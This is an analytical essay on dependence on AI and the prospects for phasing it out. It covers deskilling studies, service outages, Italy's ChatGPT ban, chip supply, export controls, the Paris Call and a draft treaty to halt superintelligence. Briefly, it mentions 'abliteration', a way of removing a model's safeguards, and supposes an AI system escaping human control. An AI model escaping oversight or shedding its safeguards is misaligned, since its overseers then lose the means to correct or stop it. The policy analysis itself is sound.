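The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centers in Poland, which began to use AI routinely at the end of 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how 19 experienced doctors performed without AI before and after that date. The doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The true drop could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

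Once the centers had AI, they randomized which colonoscopies used it, but not which doctors got used to it. The study was therefore not a randomized trial of deskilling, and anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Margondai and colleagues list the main objections. Patients seen before and after the centers introduced AI differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

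The doctors had also used AI for only about three months, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the effect is real, they more likely became less attentive than forgot how to look, and their attention might recover quickly. The study justifies a proper trial, but it is weak evidence that the doctors lost skill.

The evidence is somewhat better for people who are still learning. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper warning about deskilling, describes a trial in which people who learned with AI understood code less well and were worse at reading and debugging it. They were not significantly faster either, and passive users did worst. In another trial it cites, almost 1,000 consultants tried data science tasks, and those with AI performed better, but this doesn't show that they learned the skills. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, more encouraging laboratory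 experiment, in which students who worked with a chatbot improved their coding but gained little in debugging. Both coding experiments found weak results for debugging, the skill a programmer most needs when AI makes a mistake.

A much-discussed experiment on essay writing provides weaker evidence. Of the participants who wrote with a chatbot, 83 percent could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. But the experiment had only 54 participants, and critics have published a list of problems with its analysis. Failing to remember a text that the chatbot largely wrote is also poor evidence of a lasting loss of ability.

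Research on calculators gives reason to doubt that AI will make people less able. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. But a calculator only does the arithmetic, while a chatbot can also choose the approach and write the answer. Aviation may be a closer parallel, because pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual flying skill but get worse at noticing problems and deciding what to do.

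Passive use of AI probably slows learning, then, while nobody has yet shown convincingly that experienced workers lose what they know.

### Organizations and their code

An organization can depend on AI even if none of its staff has lost any skill. Suppose AI lets 100 programmers produce 40 percent more, and the company cuts the team to about 71 and keeps its output the same. If the AI disappears, output falls to about 71 percent of what it was before the company adopted AI. A company that had kept all 100 would return to its old output.

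*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of two coding tools, reviews earlier estimates from real work of how many more code changes projects accepted when programmers had AI. The estimates range from no effect to about 40 percent more, and some of the large early gains faded within months.

*AIDA* (2026) tested this more directly by measuring what happened when AI services failed. The paper recorded 709 disruptions at 17 AI companies and compared them with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain. These traders run small programs that profit from the order in which transactions are processed, and every new program leaves a public record. During an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67 percent of normal. It stayed low for two more days, then rose to 123 percent the next day.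 If each day would normally have had the same number of releases, the rebound made up for only part of the loss, leaving the four-day total about 15 percent below normal.

Programs already running were unaffected. In an hour-by-hour analysis, arbitrage trading stayed at 99 percent of its usual level during outages, which also makes it less likely that a wider internet failure caused the drop in releases. These traders may be unusually quick to adopt new tools, so other industries could react less to outages. But the result is consistent with how AI-assisted code works, since it keeps working without AI until somebody has to change it.

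The largest recent outage was on September 3, 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. Anthropic's trouble began at about 13:23 UTC, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the company closed the incident three hours later. The companies identified no common cause. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, noted that programmers who used a coding agent could not simply switch to a rival, since the obvious ones were down too. The title, which means "three hours without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok", exaggerates the overlap. OpenAI's problems started at about 14:43 UTC and Grok recovered about an hour later, according to Monitor's Slovenian report *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), so the three failures overlapped for roughly an hour.

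Monitor remarked that daily life continued during the outage, though people had to write their own code again. This is only mildly reassuring, because most office work can wait an afternoon. A short outage mainly delays work, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent withdrawal would do.

### Public services and defense

China turns off some AI features every June during the gaokao, the national college entrance exam. In 2026, 12.9 million people registered for it, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). On the first morning, two reporters outside an exam site in Shenzhen sent a picture of a mock exam paper to Doubao, a popular chatbot. On one phone, Doubao replied that the feature was closed during the exam for fairness and would reopen after each session. Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused, according to the reporters' article, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*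 (2026).

The shutdown was narrow. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026) reports that Doubao's customer service had said the app would otherwise work normally. The exam site itself used AI to watch for cheating. Afterwards, students went back to AI for advice on where to apply. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) cites a survey in which 78.4 percent of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draw up application plans.

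The gaokao therefore shows that a country's main AI companies can withdraw a feature on schedule, at least for a few days and for a purpose most people accept. It is a poor test of dependence, because candidates may not take a phone into the exam room anyway and nobody seems to have measured how other users coped.

There is even less evidence on other public services. The Polish clinics kept running without AI, and a drop in detection, if real, would make their service worse but not stop it. A benefits office that had replaced its caseworkers with AI could be in much more trouble if it lost the AI, for the reason Doctorow gives.

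An army may depend on AI even if its soldiers have lost no skill, because its strength matters relative to an enemy's. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* notes that AI has already spread to military arsenals. According to Changing Lanes, Prussia used dynamite, which France did not yet have, against French fortifications in 1870. An army that gave up AI while its enemies kept it could be at a similar disadvantage, even if its soldiers fought as well as before. Drivers whose country gave up leaded gasoline faced no such disadvantage when a neighboring country kept it.

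### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

The best-studied withdrawal happened in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April. Economists studied what programmers did without ChatGPT by comparing users in Italy with users elsewhere on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Within three weeks of the ban's start, Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more users and reached different conclusions. Bonabi and colleagues then studied a longer period.

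| Study | Users in all countries | Compared with | Period | Main results for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | March 27 to April 11 | Software releases down about 50% for two business days, then normal |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before the ban and four after | No overall effect on experienced users; less experienced users about 10% more likely to be active for two days |
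| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity down 6.4%; use of new programming languages down 8.4% |

The 2023 paper's claim that output fell by half is misleading. It refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program and are rare. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of the users in that analysis made a release, and the ban cut this by about 1.2 percentage points. This result applies only to users who listed an employer or other organization, and their total activity did not change significantly. The later version of the paper is more reliable on the first few days of the ban, and it found only a small drop in experienced users' routine work, such as fixing bugs.

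Less experienced programmers may have done better without ChatGPT because it was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52 percent of programming questions incorrectly. Models have since improved so much that this result is probably out of date.

Bonabi and colleagues think the earlier studies missed the effect because software takes weeks to write. That is plausible, but a longer period also leaves more time for unrelated events to affect one country and not another. They also count using a new programming language as gaining a skill, but a programmer can use a language with ChatGPT's help without learning it. The 8.4 percent drop could mean that the ban slowed learning, or that people stopped using languages they could not manage alone.

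All three studies probably understate what a complete withdrawal would do. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard stayed available. The first paper found that Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and that more of them used Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. This is good evidence that people find ways round a national ban within days. ChatGPT was also only four months old, too new for companies to have reorganized around it, so Italy's experience is poor evidence of what people would lose after years of use.

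### When dependence does harm

Most people could not do their jobs without electricity, but nobody calls that an addiction. The PFAS essay observes that people who compare AI with electricity are usually arguing against holding back innovation. The comparison also supports a stronger claim, that dependence on a useful tool does no harm in itself. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, but few people now think literacy made humanity less intelligent. If AI does a task reliably and cheaply, losing the ability to do it without AI may matter as little as forgetting how to saddle a horse.

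This is a good reply to anyone who treats every lost skill as damage, but it is weaker where users have to check AI's work. A power failure is obvious, while a wrong answer from AI can look just like a right one. A doctor or programmer may therefore need the old skill both while AI is working and when it stops. This reason for keeping the skill becomes weaker as models become more reliable, and for some tasks AI may already make fewer mistakes than the person checking it.

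Better evidence could separate harmful dependence from the ordinary kind. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" that amounts to this:

λₜ = quality of unaided decisions at time t after repeated use of AI − quality of unaided decisions at time t if the person had never used AI

λₜ is negative if using AI has made people worse at deciding alone, and positive if it has made them better. It compares them with people who never had AI, because skills can change over time for other reasons. The Polish study had no such comparison group.

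Fan proposes a similar test for learners. With learners' consent, researchers would link their AI use to separate tests of what they can do alone, and would vary whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. Organizations could run a simpler check by switching AI off for a day without warning. A team that works more slowly but makes no more mistakes than usual has an ordinary dependence. If nobody can fix the code, or staff miss errors they would once have caught, the dependence is harmful even if AI has raised output every year.

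### What AI users would lose

Most drivers noticed no loss when they switched to unleaded gasoline, because refiners could remove the lead and keep the octane. Nobody can separate AI's benefit from its risk to skill as neatly, because AI saves people effort by doing work that would otherwise help them learn and stay in practice. The nearest equivalent to unleaded gasoline might be an AI that gives hints and feedback instead of answers. That could protect skills, but many users would see it as a worse product because it would save them less time. Switching from one company's model to another's would restore users' output without reducing their dependence.

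People who gave up AI entirely would immediately produce less and might be out of practice. Companies might have to rehire for jobs they had cut and repair code that none of their staff had written. The loss could be greatest for people who trained with AI from the start. Drivers who switched to unleaded gasoline already knew how to drive, but some of these workers would be doing parts of their job without AI for the first time.

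## Which states and companies could keep AI in use after others stopped

A country that gave up AI would lose output at once, and companies in countries that kept it could take its customers. How much these holdouts would matter depends on whether everyone else had halted frontier development, which means training models more capable than today's, or ended the everyday use of existing models in offices, hospitals and programming. Frontier training takes thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers, but some existing models run on a single computer, so a holdout would find it much easier to keep using AI than to keep improving it.

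### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply nearly all the fast memory the chips need. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, estimates that about 75 percent of their total performance is in the United States and 15 percent is in China.

Among countries with their own chip industries, China is the most likely to keep using AI after others stop, but its chip output is small. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11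 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, rising to nine times in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios puts the computing power Nvidia produces at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

American chip exports could narrow the gap in computing power faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

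This concentration resembles Innospec's position in the last years of TEL. But TEL's shrinking market kept new producers away, while the market for AI chips is growing, and Huawei would have even more reason to invest in it if foreign suppliers stopped selling. Chips also last longer than fuel additives. Algeria used up its TEL within about a year of Innospec's last sale, but a data center can run for several years on the chips it has. If large countries gave up AI, holdouts could buy those countries' used chips cheaply unless somebody tracked them.

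### Models that nobody can recall

A refinery that used tetraethyl lead (TEL) had to keep buying it, and a roofing factory that uses chrysotile has to keep buying chrysotile. An open-weight model doesn't need to be resupplied. Once its developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and copy the file as often as they like. The developer cannot take it back or find out who has it.

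Companies can withdraw a closed model because it runs only on computers they control. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful AI (Newsday, 2026). The order showed that a government can cut off foreign users quickly, and it gave other countries a reason to prefer models they can run themselves.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models, which can do worse on long or unusual jobs, but a state or company that kept using AI would not need the best model to keep its offices running.

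Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Some of the fall comes from new models, so a halt to frontier development would slow it. Better hardware also lowers the cost. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

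China's shortage of chips would therefore be a serious handicap in training frontier models and a much smaller one in everyday use.

### Governments and companies that export AI

The United States promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created a program to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government can support these sales with loans and guarantees. It also restricts some exports, such as sales of the most advanced chips to China, but it does this to protect the American lead and national security, and has shown no wish to reduce the world's use of AI.

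Chinese companies have won foreign users partly by letting them download and adapt models, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not to those that sell access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licenses.

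The draft's numerical criteria include training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the world's top ten. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the licenses as nearly automatic and reported that two large developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered under the temporary rules and released models. However, a state outlet has reason to reassure foreign customers, and the final rules could be stricter. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Even strict rules would not affect the copies that people abroad already have.

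AI companies have lobbied over such rules. TechRepublic reports that people in the Chinese industry warned regulators that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of the companies' suggestions. Time magazine reported in 2023, citing documents obtained from the European Commission, that the American company OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default.

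That is ordinary lobbying over how to regulate a growing product, so it is weak evidence of how companies would react to a phase-out. The money at stake is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about forty times what Russia probably earns from chrysotile exports in a year. Russia has defended those exports at treaty meetings since 2006.

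### What holdouts would gain

A country that kept leaded gasoline after its neighbors switched gained almost nothing, but one that kept AI could gain customers. Suppose AI lets its programmers produce 20 percent more, about the middle of the range of estimates from real workplaces. If wages and quality were the same, their employers could charge about 17 percent less for each piece of work, and clients in countries without AI would send their programming there.

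Some AI use would then move abroad rather than end. A government could ban imports of work done with AI but would struggle to enforce the ban, because nobody can reliably tell whether a contractor used AI to write a program or a legal brief, whereas a laboratory can find chrysotile in a roofing sheet. People there could also connect to foreign services, as Italians tried to do within days of the ChatGPT ban.

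These gains would be smaller if AI dependence proved as harmful as its critics fear. But a government would see the new contracts immediately and the lost skills only years later. The delay before asbestos cancers appear has similarly weakened the case for banning chrysotile.

Armed forces would have a stronger reason to hold out, because the military advantage of keeping AI would grow as more countries stopped.

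### What governments have agreed to so far

On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six states as signatories, the states being France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine states, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but only the first includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the text was still open to new endorsements, which explains the added states but not Sakana AI's absence from the second list.

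*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The signatories set no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

Signatory developers promised to build mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training. That wording excludes copies of open-weight models that other people run. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's safeguards, in these copies, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. They describe reliable AI as an unprecedented driver of progress and want it to be widely available. They could therefore support limits on frontier models and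 still refuse to end everyday use of AI.

The United States and China matter more to a halt in frontier development than all the signatories combined. They have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. Neither step limits what their companies may train.

Talks at the United Nations are moving slowly. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres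 called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. If the framework requires consensus, a few governments could block it, as a few have blocked the listing of chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention.

### When a few holdouts leave most of the harm

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global public goods by whose efforts determine the outcome. Slowing climate change depends on all countries' combined effort, so a country that does nothing cancels only part of what the others achieve. Eradicating smallpox depended on the country that did least, because the virus could spread again from anywhere it survived. Other goods, such as an end to nuclear testing, require every country to refrain from doing something.

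Suppose six holdout states account for 5 percent of the world's AI use. If harm is proportional to use and adds up country by country, 5 percent of the harm remains. Leaded gasoline roughly fit this pattern. Most of the lead stayed near the roads where drivers burned the fuel, so other countries got nearly the full benefit of their bans while Algeria was still selling leaded gasoline.

Now suppose that 24 developers worldwide could each train a model that might cause a global disaster, and that six of them, one in each holdout state, carry on after the others stop. If each developer independently has a probability p of causing the disaster, the probability that at least one of n developers does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The holdouts' share of AI use no longer matters:

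| Chance that each developer causes the disaster | Risk with 24 developers | Risk with 6 holdouts | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 6% | 27% |
| 10% | 92% | 47% | 51% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 98% | 98% |

The common warning that one holdout would leave everyone in the same danger is correct only if any developer who got that far would probably cause the disaster. If each developer's chance is small, persuading most of them to stop removes most of the risk. But small risks accumulate over time. If each of the six holdouts has a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster each year, the chance that it happens within 30 years is about 84 percent.

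The calculation treats all developers as equally dangerous, which they would not be. Those who refused to stop might be the least careful, but they might also be the least able to train such a model, particularly if they could not buy chips.

Skill loss from relying on AI fits the country-by-country pattern. If Polish doctors become less attentive because they use AI, the harm falls on patients in Poland, and Poland can reverse it whatever other countries do. Job losses are also mainly national, though trade would spread some of them abroad.

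The harms from fraud and cyberattacks also accumulate, but they cross borders. Criminals could move to states where AI was still legal, or download an open-weight model anywhere, so holdouts with 5 percent of AI use might be responsible for much more than 5 percent of the attacks.

An engineered disease that spreads between people fits the other pattern, because one release could harm every country. So does an AI system that escapes human control and cannot be stopped. Barrett's smallpox case is the closer guide to these dangers, because eradication required the campaign to succeed everywhere, including in the poorest and most remote places.

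Military AI fits neither pattern well. A holdout's weapons could do most of their damage to countries that had given up theirs, so each country that stopped could make the next one more reluctant to follow.

Countries could therefore reduce the harm of AI dependence one at a time, although competition would make this expensive. A halt to frontier development, however, would have to include nearly all capable developers if its supporters are right about how dangerous the next models would be.

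### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement for such a halt. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They want to postpone it until people learn to build it safely, possibly for decades.

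The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, initially as its only members. Other countries could join the agreement but not veto it. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at one hundredth of the computing power that Yuyuan Tantian gives as a criterion in China's draft export controls. It would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. DeepSeek and OpenAI have already published the weights of these two models, so people could keep running them.

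To enforce the limits, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could still break the rules, but only slowly. At half their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

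Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips that need two years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in less than three months two years from now. In a little over four years, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need 10²² and require no approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines inspections. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

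Under the draft, members could offer countries that stay out security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as incentives. They would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a country still pursued superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

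Export controls are the most believable part of the plan by Scher and colleagues, because few companies make advanced chips. Disruption would be far more dangerous, especially against a state with nuclear weapons. The plan also depends completely on two governments that have not signed the Paris Call. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and they propose starting with transparency measures. They also acknowledge that countries outside the agreement and secret projects in member countries could make the plan fail.

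The draft deliberately preserves the use of existing models, so it is not a plan for ending AI dependence. It could even encourage more use, because it offers access to AI as a reward for joining. If the halt came after somebody had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, members would have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to halt development early, since controls on use would be more invasive.

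### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that restrictions can keep dangerous AI from spreading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Controls on those weapons were costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. Its methods are well known, rival states can match the most advanced models within months, and open-weight models soon give the public similar abilities.

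Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, governments should spend that time preparing for the capabilities to spread. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, access to closed ones, and perhaps researchers' movements. It might then have to do the same for the next powerful digital technology. They point out that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

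Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids, screen orders for synthetic biology products, and track dangerous materials. Free programs have searched for software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and they helped defenders because defenders could use them as well as attackers could. Kapoor and Narayanan do not promise a smooth transition. They recall that teenagers once brought down major websites, and concede that the US government is bad at the slow, coordinated work that resilience needs.

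They object to drastic measures partly because AI may turn out to be less exceptional than its critics think. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI behaved like earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that they may be right about the labor market, but AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. That possibility is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not show that restrictions would work.

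The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, argued that AI's risks emerge in ways even its developers don't predict. That unpredictability supports caution about new models, but also makes it harder to know which defenses to build. Resilience still has an advantage, because a hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from many kinds of attack.

Scher and colleagues reply more directly to the argument for defense. They say some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper than any protection against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers could do great damage first. Screening orders would make an engineered disease harder to produce, but a single failure could be enough, and holdouts matter most in such cases.

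Kapoor and Narayanan are right about models that people can already download. They are less convincing about models that nobody has trained yet, because advanced chips are a physical bottleneck, as China's shortage of them shows. They consider export controls on chips modest and legitimate, but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the next models could do harm so large and sudden that societies couldn't adapt. Scher and colleagues think this is likely enough to justify stopping development, while Kapoor and Narayanan would want much stronger evidence first.

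Resilience has a clear advantage over a treaty because it does not need the consent of any holdout. But it would make everyday use of AI harder to end. Kapoor and Narayanan want hospitals and power companies to test their own systems with AI. If a hospital relied on AI to find flaws before attackers did, it could not safely give up AI while attackers could still run an open-weight model.
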